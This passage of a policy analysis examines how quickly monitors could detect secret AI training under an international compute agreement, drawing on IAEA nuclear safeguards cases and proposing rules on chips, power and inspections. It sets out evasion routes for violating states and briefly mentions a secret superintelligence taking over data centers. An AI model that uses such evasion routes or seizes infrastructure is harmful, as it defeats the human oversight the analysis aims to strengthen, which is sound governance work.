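Opinions differ most on this point, partly because people have different violations in mind. If an agreement bans training above a certain size, a site with 100,000 H100s can break any of the proposed limits, whatever its share of the world's computing power.

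The AI Futures Project worries about a slower threat, in which a hidden project automates AI research and reaches superintelligence first. It argues that a hidden project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would progress slowly, because about half of the world's 200 million would be doing AI research openly, 200 times as many as the hidden project would have. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project calculated that even the full 1.5% would need more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage.

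Some readers doubt that the hidden project would need until about 2044, because in the scenario an unrestrained race would have produced superintelligence in 2031, only about a year after the pause takes full effect. Larsen's estimate from the previous section, that a tenfold cut in computing slows progress by a factor of six, implies that this year of work would take even longer than fourteen years. A two-hundredfold cut would stretch it to about 60 years, or about 18 at the mild end of Larsen's range. The hidden project would be faster than that because it could copy published research. However, the estimate may not hold across more than two tenfold cuts, and a single discovery that greatly reduced the computing needed for AI training could shorten the wait considerably.

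Chip wear may also limit a long project. The critic who trusts espionage suggests that most AI chips fail after around five years of use. If so, a project that can't replace them would lose much of its capacity before the decade was over. Nobody has much experience with AI chips that old.

How much the hidden share matters also depends on what the agreement allows everyone else to do. Under *Plan A*, companies keep adding chips and training better models in the open, so 100,000 hidden chips would give their owner little advantage. If the parties had instead stopped AI development and dismantled the factories, the same 100,000 chips might be among the most powerful left in the world. A co-author of the scenario raises this as an objection to a full shutdown. A critic replies that a secret superintelligence would be less dangerous after a shutdown, because it would have few robots and data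 centers to take over, and building new ones would attract attention.

People also disagree about whether either government would try to hide a site. Leaders who feared AI enough to sign a strict agreement might be too frightened to break it in secret. But a government could believe that AI is dangerous and still want a slightly better system than its rival's. That temptation remains however strict the limit is, so negotiators can't safely assume that nobody will prepare a hidden site.

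## What does the nuclear record show about hidden and declared plants?

Foreign governments discovered three secret nuclear plants in Iran and Syria before any had made material for a bomb, but only one to six years after construction began. Informers, spies and satellites exposed the plants, rather than routine inspections. At declared plants, inspectors aim to notice a violation within about a month, but they need access to do so. Iran has kept them out of its enrichment plants since June 2025.

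The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, has to look for both secret plants and misuse of declared ones. Monitors of an AI agreement would have to look for the same two kinds of cheating. In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA uses "diversion" for removing nuclear material from peaceful use, and "misuse" for making undeclared material at a declared plant. Misuse is the closer match to diverting a data center, because the equipment stays in place and only its work changes.

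Inspectors used to concentrate on declared plants. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) reports that after the 1991 Gulf War, they learned Iraq had run a large secret weapons program in parallel with its inspected research, some of it near the inspected work. The IAEA then began checking whether declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997 it adopted a model additional agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and information in states that accept it.

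### How quickly inspectors need to notice

The IAEA bases its inspection schedule on conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA sets the longest acceptable detection delay for each type of material at roughly that material's conversion time.

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
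| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | one month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | one year |

For its conversion times, the IAEA assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, and so has in effect completed the preparation described in the previous section.

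Even so, the goals allow a violator a lot of time. A state with bomb-grade metal could finish the parts in 7–10 days, so an inspector who came at the end of the month would be about three weeks late. The conversion time excludes transport and final assembly, which would take up some of those three weeks. Inspectors can also miss a diversion. The IAEA plans its sampling for a 90% chance of detection in some cases and only 20% in others. If a monthly check had a 20% chance of detecting a diversion, the formula used earlier for satellite images would give a mean delay of four and a half months.

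By the same reasoning, monitors would have to check a site with 100,000 H100s about every seven hours to catch a training run of 10^24 FLOP.

### Natanz, Fordow and al-Kibar

The dates of the three secret projects are approximate, because governments rarely reveal when their intelligence agencies first noticed something.

| Plant | Work began | Foreign governments knew | Public exposure | First operation |
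|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran | about 2000–2001 | by mid-2002, perhaps earlier | August 2002 | June 2003 (first test with uranium) |
| Fordow, Iran | 2006, or late 2007 by Iran's account | site watched for several years, purpose clear in early 2009 | September 2009 | December 2011 |
| al-Kibar, Syria | 2001 | building found about 2005–2006, purpose clear in spring 2007 | September 2007 to April 2008 | never |

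Natanz is an enrichment site, where centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise the share of uranium-235, the form a bomb needs. The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group in exile, named the site at a press conference in Washington in August 2002. Satellite images released that December showed large halls that builders were preparing to bury. Inspectors first visited in February 2003 and found about 160 finished centrifuges and parts for roughly 1,000 more. Iran put uranium into the first centrifuge four months later, but the site was still years away from being able to make enough enriched uranium for a bomb.

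Iran built Fordow, a smaller enrichment plant, inside a mountain near Qom. US officials said they had watched the site for several years before they were confident of its purpose, because early tunneling can have many uses. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 21 September 2009, apparently after learning that others knew about it. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced the plant's existence four days later. US officials thought the plant was at least a few months from being able to operate, and inspectors found no centrifuges there that October. Enrichment began 27 months after the announcement, though exposure may have slowed the project.

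The closest call was at Al-Kibar, where Syria was building a reactor that could make plutonium and, according to US intelligence, had North Korean help. American analysts found a large building near the Euphrates in satellite images, but couldn't tell what it was for. Photographs from inside, which Israel obtained in spring 2007, showed that it was a reactor. Israel bombed it on 6 September, when by the US assessment it was weeks or months from operation. The IAEA took until May 2011 to conclude that the building had very likely been a reactor.

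At both Fordow and al-Kibar, analysts found the construction well before they understood its purpose. Similarly, an analyst can see the shell of a data center long before the cooling equipment makes its purpose clear. Fordow's purpose became clear about three years after work resumed in 2006. A developer building at Abilene's pace could have finished a first data center building in less than half that time.

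The three cases probably make detection look better than it is, because a plant that nobody found would not be on the list. Governments still pay for human sources. The United States, for example, recently offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026).

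### How the 2015 agreement lengthened breakout

In July 2015, Iran reached a nuclear agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The negotiators defined breakout time as the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, excluding the time needed to build it. Before the agreement, the US government estimated Iran's breakout time at two or three months and wanted it to be at least a year.

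Two limits did the most to lengthen the time Iran would have needed to make enough material for a bomb. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed, roughly half of them running, and agreed to enrich with only 5,060. It also agreed to keep no more than 300 kg of uranium gas, enriched to at most 3.67%. That much gas contains about 7 kg of uranium-235, while the IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for a bomb, so Iran would have had to start mostly from natural uranium.

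Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, so breakout time is roughly:

breakout time = work still needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × work per centrifuge per year)

The table assumes 0.9 units a year for each of Iran's older machines. The last row uses the stock Iran had built up by 2025 but keeps the number of machines at the agreement's limit, to show the effect of the stock alone.

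| Case | Starting material | Work needed for one bomb | Centrifuges running | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agreement | large stock at about 3.5% | about 1,500 units | 9,900 | 2 months |
| Under the agreement | capped stock plus natural uranium | about 4,400 units | 5,060 | 12 months |
| With the 2025 stock | uranium at 60% | about 60 units | 5,060 | 5 days |

These figures are rough and leave out the time needed to reconnect the machines. Some critics of the agreement put the breakout time closer to seven months, because Iran could have reinstalled better centrifuges from storage.

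Inspectors could visit Natanz daily, and instruments there measured enrichment levels continuously. Inspectors would probably have learned of a violation at this declared plant within days, leaving most of the year to respond.

### How the margin disappeared

The United States left the agreement in May 2018. Iran exceeded the stockpile limit in July 2019 and began enriching to 60% in April 2021. US officials estimated the breakout time at about 12 days in early 2023 and probably less than a week in May 2025.

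Inspectors could still catch misuse during those years. In January 2023, on an unannounced visit to Fordow, they found that Iran had changed how it connected some of its centrifuges. The IAEA, quoted by Crisis Group, complained that Iran had made a substantial change related to highly enriched uranium without giving notice. The head of Iran's atomic energy organization called the IAEA's account incorrect.

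Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the attacks began. At 60%, that much uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the amount the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb. The uranium and some centrifuges probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

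The strikes seem to have lengthened the breakout time. Before June 2025, US intelligence estimated that Iran could make a weapon in three to six months, and afterwards it estimated nine months to a year, as Middle East Eye (2026) reported in May, citing Reuters. These estimates include the time to build the bomb, so they can't be compared with the figure of less than a week.

But the detection delay grew too. The IAEA stopped its inspections after further attacks in February 2026, and by June it had returned only to the Bushehr power plant, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). By mid-November 2026, the IAEA had not checked the highly enriched uranium for 17 months, compared with a goal of one month. Those 17 months are longer than the highest US estimate of the time needed to make a weapon, so inspections alone can't show that any of the detection window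 is left, though intelligence agencies presumably know more.

Satellite images have shown the IAEA regular traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but the agency can't confirm what people are doing at the damaged sites without going inside.

Iran declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Dawn reported that in March 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, could not say whether it was "simply an empty hall". Until monitors can check a declaration, it gives them little more than a rough idea of where to look.

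The formal response has also been slow. The IAEA's governing board found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025, over concerns that had gone unresolved for more than six years. The board is supposed to report such a finding to the UN Security Council, but it had not done so 15 months later, when four governments proposed a resolution to make the report, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). Israel, by contrast, acted about six months after it obtained the photographs of al-Kibar.

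### Notice when a state decides to build

Under the IAEA's original rule, a state normally had to submit the design of a new plant no later than 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive, so it could legally spend years on construction without telling anyone. The current rule, modified Code 3.1, requires design information as soon as the state decides to build or authorizes construction, whichever comes first, and more detail as the design develops.

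The change gives inspectors more time if the state obeys. If it doesn't, a satellite image of undeclared construction is evidence of a violation years before the plant could operate.

Whether Iran declared Fordow on time depends on which rule applies. Enrichment began there in December 2011, so under the 180-day rule Iran could have waited until about June 2011 to declare the plant, and its September 2009 letter was almost two years early. Under the modified rule, the letter was at least two years late, because by Iran's own account construction had started in the second half of 2007.

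Iran had accepted the modified rule in 2003 but announced in 2007 that it would return to the old one, arguing that its parliament had never ratified the change. It applied the modified rule again under the 2015 agreement, then stopped in February 2021. The IAEA says Article 39 of Iran's inspection agreement allows such changes only if both sides consent. Iran is the only country with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive inspection agreement that doesn't apply the modified rule. As a result, the IAEA has received no early designs for the new reactors Iran has announced.

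The IAEA has the stronger legal argument, but it has not received the designs. An AI agreement that applied the same rule to data centers would need a consequence for any party that stopped following it.

### Where the analogy fails

Enriched uranium accumulates, so an inspector who arrives late can still weigh it and measure its enrichment. Uranium may leave traces even after it is removed. Iran tested centrifuges at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, and renovated the building before letting inspectors take samples in August 2003, but the inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium.

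Computing leaves no such stock. After a training run, the chips are the same as before, and the product is a model that its owner can copy to another site. Monitors can't measure what they missed unless they have trustworthy records from the time. The 2015 agreement allowed up to 24 days to settle a dispute over access to a suspicious site. That delay was tolerable for uranium, but 100,000 H100s could complete more than four fifths of a 10^26 FLOP run in that time.

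Chips accumulate, so they are more like centrifuges than like uranium. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that a state acting alone can't reliably learn the details of another's computing, but that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical. They think AI agreements that resemble earlier ones on civilian nuclear energy would be about as verifiable. They judge rules about the work done in data centers unverifiable today, but expect that five years of serious effort could change that.

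Civilian use makes AI harder to monitor than uranium enrichment. Uranium centrifuges have few uses apart from making reactor fuel or bomb material, so a secret hall of them is very suspicious. Businesses, laboratories and hospitals all use AI chips, so an undeclared room of them may be innocent. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, while researchers have mapped more than 1,000 data center facilities in China.

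The amounts are also less stable for AI than for nuclear material. The IAEA's 25 kg figure was the same in its 2001 and 2022 glossaries, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given AI ability. A limit that gives ample warning when an agreement begins may therefore give very little a few years later.

Large data centers are easier to find than centrifuge plants in one respect, because they use far more power. The roughly 3,000 centrifuges that Iran planned for Fordow would probably draw about a megawatt or less, under a hundredth of what a site with 100,000 H100s needs. A site with 1,000 H100s loses most of that advantage.

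## How do the windows compare, and what would lengthen the shortest?

For a training run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100-equivalents, outside monitoring gives 5 to 17 months of warning if the violator builds a new data center. The warning is at most 7 months if the violator converts a building, and at most about three and a half weeks if the violator diverts a data center that is already running. Only new construction leaves time for a slow response even when monitoring goes badly.

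### One run by three routes

The table uses the fastest well-documented pace for each route. It allows 16 months for a new data center, based on the first building at Abilene, and six months for a conversion, based on xAI's Colossus 1, plus 29 days for the run. The window starts when crews clear the land for a new data center, when the violator secures a building to convert, or when a diverted site begins the run.

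In the favorable case, monitors have immediate access to accurate permit and utility records. In the unfavorable case, the violator's government withholds or falsifies those records, and monitors have only satellite images.

| Route and case | Breakout time | Noticed by satellite | Noticed in permits | Noticed in grid records | Window | Left after a 30-day response | Left after a 90-day response |
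|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New construction, favorable | 17 months | month 2 | before work starts | before work starts | 17 months | 16 months | 14 months |
| New construction, unfavorable | 17 months | month 12 | no | no | 5 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| Conversion, favorable | 7 months | month 3 | too late | at the start | 7 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| Conversion, unfavorable | 7 months | no | no | no | none | none | none |
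| Diversion, favorable | 29 days | no | no | day 5 | 24 days | none (6 days late) | none (66 days late) |
| Diversion, unfavorable | 29 days | no | no | no | none | none | none |

The detection times are assumptions based on the cases in earlier sections. Month 12 for new construction follows Huawei's Horinger campus, where the first finished building appeared in Epoch AI's timeline less than four months before it was running. Month 3 for conversion is when the first gas turbines reached Memphis. Permit records would have revealed that project too late, because xAI applied for a permit only after its computers were running, but the utility had known of the project since the negotiations. Day 5 for diversion assumes that hourly meter data are available and that the site previously served users, so its load changes when training begins.

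The Memphis project falls between the two conversion cases. The first press report came 99 days before the computers were running. A violator would have needed another 29 days for the run, so the window would have been 128 days. A response that took 30 days would have left 98 days, and one that took 90 days would have left 38.

Both response times are also assumptions, and both are short compared with the eleven months officials in Memphis took to settle the permit for xAI's turbines. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets a much faster timetable. An accused country would have to answer within five days, and admit inspectors within 24 hours once the executive council called for a challenge inspection (a visit to a suspected site). If the council decided at once, inspectors could enter a diverted data center on day 11, with 18 days of the run remaining.

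But the council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could call for an inspection only by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft lets countries act on credible evidence without the council's approval, with measures ranging from sanctions to military strikes, but a government would probably hesitate to order a strike before anyone had looked inside the building.

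AMC Insights (2026) proposes that unusual readings in power-grid and other data automatically trigger an inspection, so that no government would have to make an accusation. It notes that countries have historically avoided challenge inspections when a great power backed the suspected violator. Automatic inspections could save weeks, but the parties would have to accept visits to many innocent sites.

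### What changes the windows most

The next table changes one assumption at a time. In the first row, monitors recognize a new or converted site after two months and a diversion after five days.

| Change | New construction | Conversion | Diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 months | 5 months | 24 days |
| Run takes 12 days instead of 29 | 14 months | 4 months | 7 days |
| Limit of 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^26 | 14 months | 4 months | none |
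| Faster building | 9 months | 3 months | 24 days |
| A year of preparation before the agreement | 3 months | none | 24 days |
| Site below 10 MW | possibly none | possibly none | possibly none |

The 12-day run is based on Scher and colleagues' assumption that chips work at 8-bit precision and half their peak speed. This barely affects the two routes that involve building work, but it removes most of the window for diversion.

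A lower limit has the same uneven effect. With 100,000 chips, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about seven hours. This shortens the total time for a new data center by only a month, but a diverted one would finish the run before anyone had examined the first day's meter readings.

In the faster-building case, a new site takes ten months, which Meta's tents make conceivable, and a conversion takes four. Finke gives about four months for the fastest frontier data center so far, which matches Musk's count for Colossus 1. Building speed matters less if monitors can recognize a data center only by its cooling equipment, because the time they have then starts when that equipment is installed and lasts until the end of the run.

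A year of preparation, as calculated earlier, has a larger effect than any plausible increase in building speed.

A site below 10 MW can remove the window, but the violator's run would then take longer. Ten megawatts can power an entire site with about 5,000 H100s, which would need 19 months to reach 10^26 FLOP. In that time, a whistleblower or a chip inventory might expose the site. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the same site would need only six days. A low limit and a small site are therefore much harder to monitor together than either would be alone.

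Small sites will also become more powerful. With the chip efficiency that Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha data center in 2028, 10 MW of computing power could complete the 10^26 run in about four months.

### Why the shortest route matters most

A violator who could use any of the three routes would have a reason to choose the one with the shortest window. The warning that the agreement provides is then:

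W(agreement) = the smallest of W(new construction), W(conversion) and W(diversion)

If better satellites lengthened the window for new construction from 5 months to 15, but the window for diversion stayed at 24 days, the agreement's overall window would still be 24 days. Stricter monitoring of building sites could even make diversion more likely, because a violator would have less reason to build in secret.

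The violator might also build a data center openly and within the rules, then divert it years later. Monitors would have seen every stage of construction, but none of it would have been a violation.

Diversion has become easier as data centers have grown. In mid-2024, the leading ones held about 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, so a violator would have needed a whole site for this run. By its count, Colossus 2 and Abilene now have more than a million each. Switching a tenth of such a site from serving users to training would raise its peak power by only about 2%, which the utility would probably not notice. The unfavorable case for diversion is therefore the more realistic one at the largest sites, where only inspectors, meters inside the site or reports from the chips could provide warning.

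Some violations would combine conversion and diversion. GlobeSt reported that Meta's Prometheus campus began as a conventional data center in 2017 and switched to AI in early 2025. A known data center without AI chips already has a building and a power supply, and monitors might not watch it as closely as a declared AI site. In their draft, Scher and colleagues ask countries to avoid keeping AI chips and other computers in the same declared facility. Keeping them apart would make such a change easier to notice.

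The formula accounts only for time, but a violator also cares about the chance of being caught. A diverted site has a short window, but its address is known and inspectors may be inside. If they were very likely to catch a forbidden run, a government might prefer to convert a factory, even though that would take months longer. Some countries also can't choose diversion because they have no large data center to divert.

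Better monitoring of declared sites could therefore push violators toward conversion, and better monitoring of construction could push them toward diversion. Koopmanschap and Barten find that existing proposals focus more on controlling declared chips than on finding hidden ones, and they expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as limits on computing get lower. They add that research shouldn't necessarily concentrate on that search, because progress might be easier elsewhere.

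Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every site with unusually high power use, including all aluminum smelters, to check that nobody has turned one into a data center. But their draft allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. In the earlier example, electricity records reduced a list of 10,000 suspicious buildings to 200. If each visit counted as a challenge inspection, checking all 200 would take ten years. The council could raise the limit, though again only by consensus.

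Short windows also make an agreement more expensive to maintain. In Gan's model of a pause, a shorter window requires more monitoring to deter cheating, and each country will pay only as much as it gains from the pause. In the model's main example, the two sides stop paying once the window falls below 6.9 months, in month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this to month 32, while doubling it makes cooperation impossible from the start. Gan's window is the time a rival needs to catch up with the leader, which is longer than a single training run, so the 6.9-month threshold doesn't apply to the table above, but the effect of cost should be similar.

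### What the rules could do

Rules can lengthen the breakout time, allow earlier detection or speed up the response. The table gives rough estimates of these effects for the 10^26 FLOP run on 100,000 H100-equivalents.

| Rule | Effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Early notice of new sites | up to 12 more months for new construction, nothing for diversion | companies reveal their plans |
| At most 10,000 chips outside inspection | the run takes over nine months on those chips | most owners must admit inspectors or give up chips |
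| Moving chips into monitored sites | up to 29 days for diversion, fewer chips for hidden sites | relocation, inspectors, exposure of secrets |
| Shutting down surplus chips | about 27 days for diversion, or four months if the chips are stored elsewhere | lost use of the chips |
| Siting within another party's reach | same window, but a response in days instead of weeks | each side can damage the other's economy |

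### Early notice of new sites

The draft by Scher and colleagues requires 14 days' notice and the approval of the agreement's technical body before anyone moves AI chips. Its rules on chip sites don't set a notice period for buildings. At Abilene, the first racks arrived only three to four months before Building 1 was fully operational. Two weeks' notice of that delivery would have given about four months of warning, while an image of the cleared land could have given more than a year.

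A better rule would require notice when a company or government decides to build, as the International Atomic Energy Agency now requires for nuclear plants. It should cover equipment that outsiders can recognize early. If every new substation, gas plant or cooling system above 10 MW needed a declaration, whatever its purpose, an undeclared row of turbines would itself be a violation, and monitors wouldn't have to prove that the building next to it was meant for AI.

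Companies would dislike this rule because it would reveal their plans to competitors and landowners. The monitoring body could keep the declarations confidential, though the other governments would still see them. A broad rule would also affect factories and hospitals that have nothing to do with AI.

Parties also have to decide how much notice a country must give before it leaves the agreement. The four months that Finke recommends would be shorter than usual. About 72% of the 86 international agreements in a 2010 study required at least that much notice. Finke's figure depends on construction not getting faster, which it might if the agreement restricted smaller data centers that take less time to build.

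Scher and colleagues propose 12 months' notice, but notice alone would not be enough, because a country with 100,000 chips could complete the run four times in four months. Their draft therefore requires a departing country to give up or permanently disable its larger chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment during the notice period. They acknowledge that a determined country might refuse, as North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests.

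An agreement with a fixed end date creates a similar problem without anyone giving notice. Finke warns that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing to expand.

### Limits on installed chips and spare power

An agreement can make diversion slower by limiting the number of chips a party could divert. The limit depends on how long monitors need to detect a violation (D) and how long governments need to respond (R):

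largest number of chips = forbidden FLOP ÷ (FLOP/s per chip × (D + R))

With 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per H100, the speed behind the 29-day run, the limits are as follows.

| Time needed to detect and respond | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 days (5 + 30) | 830 | 8,300 | 83,000 |
| 95 days (5 + 90) | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 year | 80 | 790 | 7,900 |
| 2 years | 40 | 400 | 4,000 |

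A response time of 90 days would therefore require a limit of 30,000 H100-equivalents, about 0.15% of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's world total. No party with a large AI industry could meet this limit if it covered all chips. It makes more sense as a limit on uninspected chips, with a different safeguard for the rest.

The limit would also have to apply to each party's total, because a violator could link several sites for one run.

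The 16-chip limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues follows similar reasoning. Under their assumptions, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP.

The essay *AI Breakout Time*, published in September 2026, proposes setting every limit this way. It defines breakout time as the time needed to get from the best permitted AI to a dangerous one, including both research and training. Using the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as its model, it recommends a breakout time of two to three years, so that the true figure would be at least one year even if the estimate were badly wrong. An agreement could lengthen this time by allowing fewer chips or only weaker models. The essay suggests that a pause with a stronger model might be about as safe as one with a weaker model and twice as many chips.

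The principle seems right because it starts from the time governments need. But nobody can yet measure how long it would take to get from a permitted model to a dangerous one, and the essay's figures are partly guesses. The essay also recommends destroying some of the most capable current models, which their owners would strongly resist.

A limit on chips needs a matching limit on spare power. If the owner of a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could add a third more by filling empty racks, the run would take 22 days instead of 29. Replacing all the chips with those projected for 2028, while using the same power, would shorten it to 11 days. Limiting the size of the grid connection and cooling equipment would prevent the owner from adding chips but not from replacing them, so inspectors would also have to check deliveries.

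Companies keep spare power for growth and breakdowns, so a tight limit on it would make their services less reliable and delay new capacity. The draft by Scher and colleagues would instead allow limits on the world's annual chip production that leave enough for replacements and modest growth. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include production limits.

Slower network connections could also make a diversion take longer. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips that exchange data quickly among themselves but have only a slow connection to the outside. That would be enough to answer users' text requests but not to train a large model efficiently across many groups. A violator would have to rewire the data center before the run, and inspectors could see the work. Nobody has measured how long the rewiring would take for 100,000 chips. Limiting connections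 this way would also prevent permitted training at the same site, so it suits data centers that only serve users.

### Moving chips into monitored sites

Moving chips into fewer, monitored sites would leave fewer for hidden data centers. Of the eight proposals, only the draft by Scher and colleagues requires this. It would require every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Large data centers could stay where they are if they accepted monitoring, while owners of small clusters would move their chips and use them remotely.

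An appendix to the draft suggests a schedule based on cluster size, with deadlines close to the time each cluster would need to reach 10^24 FLOP.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 days | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 |

The largest sites are the exception, because they could finish several such runs on the first day. The schedule gives the smallest clusters two years, while the treaty text gives every cluster 120 days. Negotiators who adopted the longer deadline would have to accept the risk, mentioned in the draft, that governments could use the extra time to hide chips.

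Chips in a monitored site can still do forbidden work, but consolidation helps against diversion because inspectors and meters can be in place before a run starts. The draft asks for continuous monitoring on site and suggests that inspectors be able to reach any cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. That is fast enough for a 29-day run but not for a seven-hour one. Each country would also have to update its register of chips every 90 days, but a violator could complete the 10^26 run three times between updates, so the register can only show where the chips are.

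*Plan A* also relies on monitored sites. Their outside connections would be so slow that copying a model over the network would take decades, according to Astral Codex Ten. This would address the risk that an owner copies a partly trained model before anyone intervenes, although a government could still try to smuggle the model out on a storage device.

Intrusive monitoring risks exposing strategic secrets and private data. An analysis in War on the Rocks argues that each added assurance measure may expose strategically valuable information, while limiting that exposure leaves doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand more assurance. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic of the AI Futures Project's scenario worries that equipment able to read the work of AI chips could let governments read what people ask AI systems. One of the scenario's authors replied that the plan would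 still work if a much larger share of users' requests were exempt from storage.

### Shutting down surplus chips

The draft by Scher and colleagues requires chips to stay off whenever monitors can't verify what the chips are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable even when other methods leave doubts, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point.

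A shutdown would also restore some of the value of outside observation. Satellites can't distinguish permitted from forbidden work at a running data center, but heat at a site that is supposed to be shut down would have no innocent explanation. If a thermal satellite passed every three days in clear weather, it would detect a restart after a day and a half on average, with about 27 days of the run remaining. A utility could see the new load within an hour.

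This is still not enough time for a 30-day response. Storing the chips under seal at another site would help much more. If reinstalling them took about three months, as filling the somewhat larger Building 1 at Abilene did, the window would grow to about four months, enough for a 90-day response. That estimate is based on a single site, and a government that had practiced the work might be faster.

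Destroying the chips would lengthen the breakout time most. A violator would then need new ones, and Scher and colleagues say a country without an existing supply chain might take a decade or more to build what it needed. But they chose to keep the chips because they think monitoring can work and want people to be able to keep using today's AI systems. At their price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, replacing 100,000 would cost about $3 billion.

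Storage seems the better compromise for chips that nobody urgently needs. The owner could get them back if the agreement ended, though chips age quickly and might be worth little by then. The rule would be much harder to apply to chips that serve paying customers, and a violator would probably divert those instead.

### Siting within another party's reach

*Plan A* puts American data centers in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, which only shortens the time it takes to respond. If monitors noticed a diversion on day 5 and the other side could shut the site down a day later, 23 days of the run would remain. Scher and colleagues mention placing data centers in third countries as an option but leave it out of their draft. They also describe switches that would let each side permanently disable the other's chips, and chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licenses.

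Leaders would have to let a rival damage their economy at will. The critic of the AI Futures Project argues that a government might use this power for reasons unrelated to AI safety, for example because its own economy depended less on AI chips. The critic also points out that radar can detect a missile launch, while the evidence for a dangerous AI project might be a disputed expert judgment. The plan has few procedures for settling such disputes before somebody destroys a data center.

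One of the scenario's authors replied that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present situation, and invited more specific proposals. Such a deal may be better overall, but it doesn't solve the problem of a 29-day run. If leaders spend a month arguing about whether a violation has occurred, the run will finish before they act, even if they could have stopped it in a day.

A reversible response would be easier to agree on in advance. The parties could allow the host country to cut a site's power for a few days whenever a meter showed signs of forbidden training and the owner couldn't explain them. A false alarm would then mean losing a few days of service rather than a data center, so governments would have less reason to hesitate.
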